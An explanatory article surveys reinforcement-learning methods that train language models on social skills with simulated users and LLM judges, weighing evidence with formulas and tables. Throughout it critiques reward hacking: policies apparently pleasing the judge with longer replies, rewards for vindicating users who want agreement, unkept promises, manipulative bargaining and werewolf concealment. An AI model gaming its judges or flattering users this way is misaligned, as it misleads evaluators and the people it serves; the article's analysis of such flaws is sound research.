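The last step uses *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models. At a given point in a conversation, the policy writes 16 alternative replies, and the reward model scores each one. The algorithm then compares every reward $R_i$ with the rest of its group:

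$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

With only four replies and rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the results would be about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the fourth reply more likely and the first less likely. Because this method compares each reply with others the policy might have given at that moment, an easy conversation doesn't make every reply in it look good.

The simulated partner doesn't answer any of the 16 replies. SOTOPIA-RL treats each turn as a separate problem and uses the reward model's prediction in place of the rest of the conversation. This saves a lot of computation, but it doesn't use the partner's ability to react to new replies.

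The trained model scored 7.17 for goal completion on the hard scenarios with GPT-4o as its partner, slightly above GPT-4o's 6.97 in the same setting. It scored 7.81 with the imitation-trained model as its partner. On the full set of scenarios, it scored 8.31 with GPT-4o as its partner, between the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Did the model learn social skill or please the judge?

Yu and colleagues argue that these gains don't come from reward hacking, meaning that the policy hasn't merely found a weakness in the partner or the judge. They changed the partner, then the judge, and finally asked people. These are the goal scores on the hard scenarios with five different partners:

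| Partner | Imitation only | Goal reward only | All three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained model | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.75 |
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.61 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.64 |

The full method beats imitation with every partner, by 1.48 points with GPT-4o but only 0.17 with Claude. GPT-4o also produced the training conversations and the attributions, so some of what the policy learned may be how to get along with GPT-4o in particular. The table also gives 7.39 for a pairing that scored 7.17 in the main results, so a difference of about 0.2 between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

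Changing the judge made less difference. All five judges scored the full method higher than imitation, by 0.86 to 1.49 points. A quirk of GPT-4o therefore can't be the only explanation, though language models may share a bias toward the same kind of reply.

The human ratings are the most informative test. Four members of the research team's own pool of annotators read 28 conversations per model, two annotators to a conversation, without knowing which model had produced what:

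| Training | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| All three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

Moving from SOTOPIA-π to the goal reward raised ratings from GPT-4o and from people by similar amounts (0.37 and 0.39). Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised GPT-4o's ratings by another 0.60 but human ratings by only 0.09, so most of the second gain does not appear in the human ratings.

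The sample is too small to settle the matter. If scores vary by about two points between conversations, the difference between two averages of 28 conversations has a standard error of roughly 0.5, so a real gain of 0.6 could easily show up as 0.09. GPT-4o's figures are also identical to its averages over the whole hard set, which suggests that the two columns don't cover the same conversations. Yu and colleagues point out that the correlation between GPT-4o and the human raters rose from 0.67 for SOTOPIA-π to 0.87 for the full method. That means GPT-4o and the raters agreed more closely on which conversations went better, but GPT-4o could still have scored all of them too high.

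Two other changes give reason to doubt the judge's high scores. The average utterance grew from 37 words after imitation to 77 after the full training, while people in the original SOTOPIA study used about 17 words per turn. Yu and colleagues correctly count the longer replies as evidence that the model hadn't collapsed into terse formulas, but longer replies also give a judge more friendly and informative-sounding text to reward. The model also became worse at keeping secrets, which wasn't part of the reward. Its secrets score on the full set fell from −0.09 to −0.61.

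GPT-4o's relationship score on the hard scenarios rose from 2.49 to 3.41, but the human raters judged only goal completion, so nobody checked whether the characters got on better. Training on the relationship reward alone also raised the goal score to 7.24, as high as training on the goal itself did. Yu and colleagues explain this by saying that rapport helps people reach their goals. That may be right, but a warm tone may instead sway both the partner and the judge, whatever the two characters agree on.

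### Better credit and explicit strategies

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, object that SOTOPIA-RL scores an utterance only by its contribution to the actual outcome. An offer can be valuable for what it makes possible, even if this partner ignored it. They replace GPT-4o's ratings with simulated continuations.

They keep some of a character's utterances, together with the partner's replies to them, delete the others, and let two models finish the conversation from there. The average score of these continuations is $v(S)$, the value of the set $S$ of utterances they kept. They then divide the credit with the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing what a team has earned. It measures how much the total rises when a member joins, averaged over every order in which the team could have assembled. For utterance $i$ out of $n$,

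$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all the character's utterances.

In their worked example, Mia wants to finish a level of a video game and Benjamin needs help with a speech. The expected score is 5.0 without any of Mia's four utterances and 8.0 with all of them. In her third utterance, she offers to stop in five minutes and then write a detailed outline. On its own, this utterance raises the score by 2.5 points, from 5.0 to 7.5. Added to the other three, it raises the score by only 1.2, from 6.8 to 8.0, because a vaguer offer had already produced some of the increase. Its Shapley value is 1.5. The other three utterances have values of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3, so the four values add up to the total increase of 3.0 points.

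Eight utterances have 256 possible subsets, and the number doubles with each further utterance. Feng and colleagues therefore sample a limited number of subsets, 98 for eight utterances, and run two continuations for each. The method's weak point is that, because utterances are deleted, a continuation may start from a conversation that makes little sense. For example, a partner's reply may accept an offer that has been deleted.

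With GPT-4o as the partner, the resulting model scored 7.18 on the hard scenarios. Feng and colleagues call this a 7.5% improvement over SOTOPIA-RL, which scored only 6.68 when they re-ran it on their own hardware. Yu and colleagues had reported 7.17 for SOTOPIA-RL, which would make the improvement 0.01. The comparisons within Feng and colleagues' own setup are more convincing. Training with continuations alone gave a score of 6.89, Shapley values alone gave 6.96, and the two together gave 7.18. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the partner, the lead over SOTOPIA-RL shrank to 0.10. The model's score fell by another 18% when Gemini 3 Pro replaced Claude.

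Five expert raters also rated this model's replies as more strategic than SOTOPIA-RL's (4.06 versus 3.41 on a scale from 1 to 5). The guidelines reserved a 5 for replies that combine several tactics, such as anchoring, framing and timing. Because a manipulative reply could score a 5, the result is evidence of cleverer bargaining but little evidence of how the model treats its partner.

In Wang and colleagues' method, the model first reasons about the situation at each turn and writes a short strategy with an objective. It then writes the reply from the strategy, without access to the earlier reasoning. Training rewards both stages. A strategy gets a higher reward if a judge predicts that it will lead to a good outcome, if it is complete, and if the reply based on it makes progress toward the goal.

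The reply's reward depends on how the judge's goal score changes. If the score was $s$ before the reply and changes by $g$, then

$$r^{\text{goal}} = \frac{\hat g + 1}{2}, \qquad \hat g = \begin{cases} g/(10-s) & \text{if } g \ge 0,\\ g/s & \text{if } g < 0.\end{cases}$$

A reply that lifts the score from 6 to 8 covers half the remaining distance to 10 and earns 0.75. One that lowers it from 6 to 3 earns 0.25.

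Such small steps are hard to measure. Wang and colleagues made eight versions of each of 50 dialogues, with changes as trivial as an extra space or a different punctuation mark, and the variance of the judge's scores for the same dialogue was as high as 0.6. They therefore use the goal reward only when the scores of alternative replies have a variance above 0.3. Otherwise, they reward the reply for following the strategy. Variance from noise can still exceed 0.3, but the goal score fell when they used higher thresholds.

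This model scored 7.65 on the hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, the highest of the methods compared here. Most of the improvement came from imitation. Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.91 when prompted to write strategies, 7.11 after imitating GPT-4o's strategies and replies, and 7.65 after reinforcement learning.

One of their sample replies shows the kind of claim a simulated partner can leave unchallenged. A character wants to reassure Sophia, an old friend who feels neglected. The strategy is to acknowledge her feelings, share a meaningful memory and propose a plan. The model reminds her of the time they got lost on a hike and found a hidden waterfall. SOTOPIA's friends have no shared past, so the model almost certainly made the hike up. A real friend would question a hike she didn't remember, but a model playing Sophia has no memories that would contradict the story and can go along with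 it.

### One model in every role

*One Model, All Roles* returns to rewarding whole conversations. A single model plays all the characters, each with its own prompt, and learns from every side of the conversation at once. When the episode ends, GPT-5 scores each character on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions, and the combined score is that character's reward. The method uses no utterance ratings or separate reward model.

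GRPO doesn't suit this setup because it compares alternative replies to the same situation, while the buyer and the seller are in different situations and affect each other's results. The researchers use an older algorithm, *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate the reward to expect from each point onward. An utterance gets credit if the reward turns out higher than that estimate. Spreading one final score over thousands of words makes the credit very noisy, so the researchers first divide the final reward among the turns, then divide each turn's share among its words.

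In 100 conversations with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting model did moderately better than a SOTOPIA-RL model on the dimensions used as rewards. Its lead was larger on five qualities that weren't part of the reward, including empathy and seeking compromise. But GPT-5 judged both, so a general bias toward the model's style would raise both sets of scores.

One of the five qualities is strategic commitment, which means using promises to win cooperation now. In the example, a character who wants fried chicken tonight promises to go to a salad bar tomorrow. The judge gives credit for the promise, but SOTOPIA's episodes don't carry over, so a model trained this way learns to make promises without ever having to keep one.

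Training on a single final score was also fragile. A bad turn can get credit because the conversation ended well, and the small models began repeating their instructions or mixing languages. The researchers had GPT-5 check each turn, withheld the reward from turns that failed, and stopped training when too many failed, because training collapsed without such measures.

They also applied the method to Werewolf, a party game in which hidden werewolves try to avoid being voted out by the villagers. The reward depended mainly on which team won. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves who survived to the end had concealed their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those who were voted out.

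## How are simulated users used to train and test an assistant's conduct over many turns?

Researchers can also train a model in its own role as an AI assistant instead of as a SOTOPIA character. The simulated user then supplies the later turns, which show how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. In some methods, the simulated user's reaction is also the reward.

### Crediting a reply with its later effects

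CollabLLM, the method of Wu and colleagues, uses the later turns. Suppose a user asks for a message declining a friend's wedding invitation. The assistant can write one at once, or it can first ask how close the two friends are and whether the user wants to give a reason. CollabLLM compares such replies in four steps:

1. The assistant writes several candidate replies at the same point in the conversation.
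2. A simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation from each candidate three times, for up to two more turns.
3. A scoring function rates each continued conversation as a whole.
4. The average of the three scores becomes the candidate's reward.

If $m$ is the reply, $h$ the conversation before it, $f$ a possible continuation and $g$ the user's hidden goal, the reward is

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid h, m)}\bigl[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\bigr], \qquad R^* = R_{\text{task}} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}.$$

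$R_{\text{task}}$ compares the result with a reference, such as the finished text the simulated user has in mind. The middle term penalizes the total number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the user has to read and write. $R_{\text{judge}}$ is an LLM judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the assistant engages with the user.

Here are invented scores for the two replies to the wedding request, with $\lambda = 0.0005$:

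| Reply and point of scoring | Task | Length penalty | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate draft, scored at once | 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Question, scored at once | 0 | −0.02 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Immediate draft, average of three continuations | 0.6 | −0.40 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Question, average of three continuations | 0.9 | −0.20 | 0.8 | 1.50 |

If the replies are scored immediately, the question scores lower than the draft because it produces no message. When the conversations continue, the user who got the draft finds it too stiff and takes two turns to correct it, while the user who got the question has a suitable message on the next turn.

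Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a real example, a request for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply wrote the code, making several assumptions nobody had asked for, and the other first asked about the user's preferences. A judge that rated only each reply's immediate helpfulness gave the code the higher score. With two or three turns of look-ahead, the question scored much higher.

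The judge also rewards questions directly, since its criteria give the top rating for engagement to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". But models trained on the same criteria without the look-ahead did worse, so the look-ahead also helps.

GPT-4o-mini played the user, with instructions to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes (such as typing "climate chnge") and avoid small talk. Avoiding small talk keeps the training on the task, but it also means the training never includes a user who digresses into something personal.

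The trained model, based on the small Llama-3.1-8B, also asked for clarification more often on a reading task it hadn't trained on. It did so for 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. However, it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%, so it had learned to ask even when there was no need.

### What 201 people thought of it

Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on real people. They recruited 201 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an anonymous assistant. The assistant was either the original Llama model, the same model instructed to be proactive, or CollabLLM. Participants first wrote down ideas, then had at least eight exchanges with the assistant. They rated the interaction from 1 to 10 every three exchanges, and rated the document and the whole experience on the same scale at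 the end.

CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. People also spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the model that had only been told to be proactive, which tended to ask needless questions. About 57% of participants rated CollabLLM's document 9 or higher, compared with 39% for the original model. Ratings rose for CollabLLM and fell for the original model in the later exchanges.

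One participant liked that CollabLLM made you "think of things you never thought of", and another complained that it asked for information they had already given. The minimum of eight exchanges probably helped CollabLLM, because someone who only wanted a quick draft couldn't stop sooner. Still, the study shows that an assistant can learn from a simulated user to ask questions that real people find useful. To examine how much such gains depend on the simulator, Suh and colleagues had 283 people compare assistants trained with different simulators.

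### The user's mood as the reward

CollabLLM needs a reference text or a correct answer to measure success, and neither exists when someone wants to talk about a quarrel with their father. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the simulated user's mood as the measure instead.

Each simulated user has a personality, a detailed background story and a hidden wish, such as wanting the other person to listen. It also has an emotion score from 0 to 100. After every reply from the assistant, the language model playing the user works through a fixed series of questions: what the reply is trying to express, whether it fits the hidden wish, what the user is thinking, and how the user feels about it. It then chooses a change $\Delta_t$ between −10 and 10 and updates the score:

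$$e_t = e_{t-1} + \Delta_t, \qquad \text{reward} = \frac{e_T}{100},$$

where $e_T$ is the score at the end of the conversation. A second prompt uses the new score and the recorded feelings to write the user's next message. If a user at 50 wants to be heard and gets a list of tips, the score might fall to 43 and the next message turn curt. At 100 the user says thank you and goodbye, and at a very low score the user breaks off the conversation. Conversations last at most ten turns.

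Wang and colleagues call these rewards verifiable because each change comes with written reasons that a person can inspect. The number can still be wrong, because it is a language model's guess at how somebody would feel.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 500 scenarios with instructions to treat the user as a friend and either improve the friend's mood or bring the two closer. On 100 new scenarios, its average final emotion score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, about the same as GPT-4o's 79.9. The share of conversations that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. In casual conversation, which wasn't part of the training, the score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, well below GPT-4o's 80.9.

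The best model wrote out its thoughts before each reply. Without this step, the same training method scored only 61.7. Models trained with a more demanding simulated user, who revealed less and reacted well to fewer kinds of support, scored lower even when tested with that same user. This may be because their early attempts at support so rarely got a good reaction that they had little to learn from.

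In Wang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, and language models also judged qualities such as depth of empathy. No people talked to the trained model or rated its conversations, so the large gain shows that the model learned what this simulated user responds well to.

Users may like responses that a good friend wouldn't give. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the assistant to agree. The assistant hears only their side, and the reward rises if they feel vindicated, whether or not they treated someone badly. In another 66, the user wants help reflecting on what happened, so the training doesn't always reward agreement. But in both cases it rewards the response the user hopes for.

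Agreeing with these users can also lower their scores. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) describes a conversation in which the RLVER model endorsed a user's hostile view of a conflict, and the user's score fell to 10. The untrained model, which kept giving general relationship advice, ended at 45. A newly trained model recognized that the user wanted credit for their creative work and reached 98. This is a single example, chosen to show the new model's advantages.

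### Feeling better and understanding more

*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward into two parts, one for the simulated user's emotional state and one for their cognitive state, meaning how they understand the problem. The weight of each part depends on how agitated the user is, following a curve specific to that user. Someone who is panicked or completely listless mostly needs comfort, while someone moderately agitated is more open to a new way of seeing things.

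As in CollabLLM, the method looks ahead. It resets the simulated user to the hidden state it had before the reply, continues the conversation for two turns, and measures the changes in emotion, $r_e$, and in understanding, $r_c$. With weights $w_e$ and $w_c$ that add up to 1, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} w_e r_e + w_c r_c & \text{if both changes have the same sign or either is zero},\\ 0.5\,r_e + 0.5\,r_c & \text{if they have opposite signs}. \end{cases}$$

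For a very upset user with $w_e = 0.8$, a reply that improves mood by 20 points and understanding by 5 gets a reward of 17. If the reply improves mood by 20 but sets understanding back by 5, the second line applies and the reward is 7.5, compared with 15 under the original weights. The equal weights reduce how much a gain on one side can make up for harm on the other, but they don't prevent it, although Bo and colleagues say they do. A comforting reply that leaves the user more confused can still earn a positive reward.

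The resulting model, NeMo, averaged 79.1 on the two states, compared with 66.9 for RLVER. With simulated users whose curves differed from those in training, the lead shrank to 3.5 points. Four annotators also compared complete conversations and preferred NeMo's on most of four aspects, including how attentive it was. Because the users in these conversations were simulated, the annotators could judge only how the support looks to an observer, not how it feels to someone who needs it. A further test on existing mental health dialogues didn't involve live users either.

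### Users who want different things

Hidden wishes also matter outside emotional support. In *PB-GRPO*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built 128 simulated users with 32 kinds of hidden preference. One is a design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. She wants someone to acknowledge how hard she has been trying. If the assistant gives advice or mentions other successful designers, her answers get shorter and she withdraws.

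Four users share each preference but differ in personality and situation, so the assistant can't learn just one response per personality. The training algorithm is a version of GRPO that still compares each conversation with others from the same user, but estimates the typical spread of rewards from all users who share that preference. After up to eight rounds of conversation, the trained assistant satisfied 64% of unfamiliar users, compared with 55% for an assistant trained with ordinary GRPO. Claude Sonnet 4 played every user and judged whether they were satisfied, and the researchers acknowledge that no people checked its judgments.

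*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests its method with people as well as simulated users. Its agents fix software or search the web to answer questions, and can stop to ask the user something. The agent receives a vague version of a precise request, and only the simulated user has the precise version. Each simulated user also has one of 20 preferences about the interaction, such as wanting no questions or accepting them only at the beginning. Eight of the preferences appear only in testing.

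The reward has three parts:

- The first part measures success on the task.
- The second depends on how much work the agent's questions cause. If the user can answer all of them from the precise request, the agent gets a bonus of 0.05. It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to do research, such as reading through the code.
- The third is a bonus of 0.05 for respecting the user's preference, or a penalty for violating it.

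An agent that solves the task but asks the user to track down the faulty code therefore loses half its reward. These were the results for locating the parts of a program that need changing, when the request was vague:

| Training | Task score | Sessions with little user effort | Sessions that respected the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
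| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

The last column covers only sessions in which the agent asked at least one question. Training on task success alone made the agent much better at the task but worse at respecting the user's preferences. The other two rewards reversed that decline and barely lowered the task score. The agent also learned to ask about every vague request in this task but seldom about precise ones.

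In the user study, 33 people with programming experience worked on 100 software problems with each of three anonymous agents, for 300 sessions. They gave the trained agent an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. GPT-5 solved 85% of the problems. The trained agent solved 71%, only one percentage point more than before training, so the improvement in its rating probably came from how it dealt with people.

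Participants found the number of questions about right in 79% of sessions, but some complained of generic or excessive questions. The agent asked participants more high-effort questions than the other two agents did, although it had asked simulated users almost none. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a gap between the effort the simulator estimates and the effort people experience.

### Testing boundaries, support and trust

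A simulated user can also test assistants that never trained with it. RLVER has 100 test scenarios for this, but the user in them is always seeking emotional support. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds situations in which the user is angry at the assistant or demands something it shouldn't give. Its 213 test scenarios are based on situations that people wrote or collected, and each conversation lasts at most eight turns.

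The simulated user starts with two scores from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for relationship (trust and willingness to engage), and updates both after every reply. Each scenario defines in advance a realistic good outcome and a clear failure. Both scores are then rescaled so that the starting point is 0, the good outcome is +1 and the failure is −1, and the final score is the average of the two rescaled scores.

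Suppose a customer demands a refund that the assistant can't grant. Anger starts at 80, and a good outcome would be 40. The relationship starts at 15, with 50 as a good outcome and 0 as a failure. By the end, the customer is a little calmer, with anger at 60, but trusts the assistant even less, with the relationship at 10. The emotion score is +0.50 because anger moved halfway to its goal, and the relationship score is −0.33 because the relationship moved a third of the way to failure. The average is about +0.08, or +8 on the scale in the table below.

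Zhu and colleagues tested 15 models with Qwen3-Max as the user. These are four of them, all from before the summer of 2026:

| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting a distressed user | +56.5 | +49.0 | +39.3 | −43.3 |
| Starting a conversation and building rapport | +43.8 | +41.5 | +31.3 | +14.6 |
| Regaining trust after the assistant's own mistake | +17.9 | +14.5 | +18.6 | −35.9 |
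| Keeping a boundary under pressure | −14.6 | −9.5 | −2.5 | −21.4 |

All 15 models scored below zero on keeping boundaries, meaning that users ended up worse off than they started. In the conversations Zhu and colleagues sampled, some models refused rigidly, with little comfort or practical explanation. Others wrote long, polite replies that missed the user's concern, so the negative scores don't mean that the models gave in.

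The scoring also doesn't separately measure whether the assistant held the boundary. If the assistant grants the refund and the simulated customer is delighted, the score will be high unless the instructions for that customer prevent it. A test for flattery that relied on the user's satisfaction would have the same problem, since people often enjoy flattery. It would need a separate check of whether what the assistant said was true.

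To check the ranking of the models, human annotators played the user in the same scenarios, talked to two anonymous models, and chose the one that handled the situation better. They made more than 4,000 comparisons. Their ranking correlated at 0.82 with the one from the Qwen3-Max simulator and at 0.70 with the one from a second simulator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each simulator favored its own model.

The annotators ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first, although it came fourth when Qwen3-Max simulated the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with both simulators but fourth with the annotators. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people liked how Gemini talked as if it and the user were on the same side, while Claude sounded more like an outside helper. The published comparison combines all four situations, so it provides little evidence that people would agree with the boundary scores in particular. The annotators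 were also acting out distress or anger that they probably didn't feel.

The same scenarios can serve as training. Zhu and colleagues reward the whole conversation for its final score, then shift credit toward the turns after which the user felt better. If $p_t$ is the improvement after turn $t$ and $\bar p$ the average over the conversation, the credit for that turn is

$$A_t = A_{\text{conversation}} + 15\,(p_t - \bar p).$$

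With improvements of 0.10, −0.05 and 0.10, the average is 0.05, and the three adjustments are +0.75, −1.5 and +0.75. These add up to zero, so pleasing the user along the way can't raise a conversation's total credit. Training Qwen3-8B this way on 2,009 other scenarios raised its average score from −22.4 to +22.4. Its score on boundaries reached only +0.2, but that was higher than the score of any of the 15 untrained models. Its average was +16.6 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user. The human comparison didn't include the trained model.

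For ordinary tasks, there is better evidence on how closely tests with simulated users match human opinion. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on math problems or documents. They had GPT-4o play the users and a language model rate the assistants. With a basic prompt for GPT-4o, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings was 0.61 for math and 0.55 for documents. When GPT-4o received a detailed profile of each person, drawn from that person's own conversation, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70. When two people worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, their own ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point out of ten in 42% of cases.

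Emotional dependence is harder to test with simulated users because it develops over weeks, while the conversations in RLVER and EIBench end after eight or ten turns. Someone who feels better after every chat but gradually stops calling their friends would produce a good score each time. A test would have to follow the same simulated user across many conversations and track their life outside the chats. It would also have to account for models that suspect they are talking to a simulation.

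## How are simulators built to behave like people?

A role-playing simulator is the cheapest kind to build, because it needs no human data, only a prompt such as this one:

> You are a person chatting with an AI system. Your sister forgot your birthday, and you want help writing to her. You dislike typing, so keep your messages short and make an occasional typo. Don't reveal everything at once.

A person whose sister forgot their birthday might open with "my sister forgot my bday what do i even say". A model prompted to play that person is more likely to write that it feels hurt, wants to stay kind and would like help with a short message, perhaps with one typo added. The assistant then doesn't have to find out how the user feels. If the assistant's draft is too stiff, the model will probably thank it and suggest a small change, while a person might just stop answering.

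Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, blame how assistants are trained. Developers optimize these models for complete, well-structured replies, and a prompt changes what the model talks about more than how it behaves. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A person who knew the answer wouldn't have asked the question, but GPT-4o, playing the user with a prompt much like the one above, tried to answer in 61% of cases. In a second test, the assistant suggested a different topic, and GPT-4o dropped its own question 29% of the time. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in the user's role more often in both tests, so a more capable assistant isn't necessarily a better simulated user.

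Newer models still reveal too much too early when they play users. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) reports that users simulated by GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro disclosed 70 to 77% of what they wanted in their first message, compared with 56% for real users. For training relational behavior, the simulators' tendency to cooperate too readily is a worse problem than their polished style, because a model can't learn to apologize well from a simulated friend who accepts any apology.

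### Personas and profiles

Developers can add a persona to the prompt. The persona can be invented, like SOTOPIA's characters, or summarized from a real person's messages. A profile summarized in one pass tends to be generic, so *MUSE* refines each profile against a real conversation in repeated rounds. In each round, a model plays the user from the current profile, and a reasoning model compares the result with what the real user did, explains the differences and rewrites the profile. The assistant in these simulations sees the original conversation and follows the original assistant's strategy, so that differences come mainly from the simulated user.

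Suppose a real customer returning a phone admitted only in their third message that they had dropped it, while the simulated customer confesses at once. The next version of the profile might describe the customer as someone who hides their own mistakes. But the profile could become a script for that one conversation, which would be little help in predicting how the customer would respond to an assistant who asked about the damage more gently.

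A persona also doesn't guarantee realistic decisions. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave models the profiles of real customers who had chatted with a merchant's service agent. The real customers left their contact details in 51% of sessions. Three models built for role-playing did so in 10 to 26%, while general-purpose models ranged from 6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 80% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro.

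### Learning from what users wrote

Naous and colleagues built a simulator, UserLM, by fine-tuning a model on WildChat to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's. They first removed near-duplicates, because a single template accounted for 81,196 conversations, which left 343,951 conversations for training. A conversation with $K$ user messages yields $K+1$ examples, one for each message and one for the decision to stop. People usually leave a chat without saying so, and the model learns to output a special end marker when they do.

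UserLM also receives an intent $g$, a short description of what the user wants. It learns the user's part of the conversation, the factor $P_U$ from the decision process described earlier, with the intent added:

$$P_U(u_{t+1} \mid c_t, g).$$

GPT-4o wrote the intents from the finished conversations. One user had asked whether two kinds of medication cause weight gain and how much weight they could lose by giving up sugar for 40 days. The intent mentions only weight loss strategies and the effect of certain drugs on weight. It is deliberately vague because a simulator given a fully detailed intent just repeats the details. Developers still need to provide some intent to steer the simulator toward a task.

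The model a simulator is trained from also matters. UserLM began as a base model, which has learned to continue text but hasn't been trained as an assistant. An AI-text detector gave UserLM's messages an average 80% likelihood of being human-written, compared with 57% when the same training started from the assistant version of the model.

UserLM behaves less predictably than a prompted model. When it asked an assistant to solve math and programming problems, it repeated an important requirement in 54% of conversations and added new demands in 44%. With GPT-4o as the user, the rates were 9% and 1%. The assistant, also GPT-4o, solved 74.6% of the problems with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM.

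Much of this drop probably occurred because the assistant never received the whole problem, although Naous and colleagues attribute it to more realistic conditions. In the math problems, every piece of information was necessary. UserLM passed on only 76.5% of the information, compared with GPT-4o's 97.1%, and the assistant's success fell from 85% to 46%. In the programming problems, the two simulators passed on similar amounts (77% and 79%), and success fell only from 70% to 63%.

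Fine-tuning a simulator on human messages makes it sound more like a person but follow its instructions less completely. For these runs, Naous and colleagues had to block certain opening words, reject UserLM messages of more than 25 words, and regenerate any that copied the intent or an earlier message word for word. In tests by Gul and colleagues, UserLM conveyed 64% of the points its task called for, compared with 80 to 86% for the strongest prompted models. If a developer asks such a simulator to play someone the assistant has let down, it may write like a real chat user but fail to show distrust.

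A simulator trained on WildChat can also learn little about how a friend or colleague reacts, because the data shows how people treat a chatbot, which they can interrupt or abandon without hurting anyone.

### Training a simulator to pass for a person

Another weakness of fine-tuning is that a recorded conversation contains only one of the many replies the person could have given at that moment. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) therefore rewards a simulator for any reply that could pass as the real user's. Its method, Turing-RL, starts with fine-tuning and continues with GRPO, the algorithm that compares several replies to the same situation.

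The simulator sees some of the user's earlier messages, a persona summarized from them and the current conversation. It writes four candidate replies, each after some reasoning. A large judge model compares each candidate with the real reply, in random order, and rates which one the user wrote. After conversion, a score $s$ of 1 means the judge confidently picked the real reply, and 7 means it confidently picked the simulated one. The reward is

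$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

A score of 4, where the judge is undecided, gives a reward of 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all give 0.67. Wang and colleagues introduced this cap because a reply that scores as much more human than a real person's probably exploits a weakness in the judge, as happened in their early experiments. If all four candidates score 5 or higher, their rewards are equal and GRPO does not favor any of them. A separate penalty applies to replies much longer or shorter than the real one.

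Human judges picked the simulated reply over the real one 57% of the time in chats with an assistant and 50% of the time on Reddit. The 57% is slightly above the 50% expected if judges couldn't tell the two apart. Real messages can be abrupt or odd, and the simulator may have learned what people expect a user to sound like, which would make it a poor source of odd behavior. The reward also covers only one reply at a time, so a simulated user could sound human at every turn and still never bring up their reason for starting the conversation.

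Gul and colleagues reward whole conversations instead. They start from a fine-tuned simulator and train it to cover its task while still sounding like a user. The resulting model, UserLM-2.0, gets the reward

$$r = q\,(c + n + t).$$

- Quality, $q$, is 1 if the conversation passes a basic check and 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats its own messages or starts writing the assistant's replies.
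- Coverage, $c$, is the share of the task's points that the user raises, according to an LLM judge.
- Naturalness, $n$, is 1 if a detector trained to tell real users from simulated ones takes the user for real, and 0 otherwise.
- Termination, $t$, is 0.2 if the user ends the conversation after raising every point, −0.2 if they end it too early, and 0 if they never end it.

Suppose the simulator has to return a damaged lamp, and the judge's list has four points, such as asking for a refund and asking who pays the postage. These are four invented conversations:

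| What the simulated user does | $q$ | $c$ | $n$ | $t$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the points over several casual messages, then leaves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Puts all four into a polished first message, then leaves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Sounds real but leaves after one point | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.05 |
| Raises everything and sounds real, but also writes the assistant's replies | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

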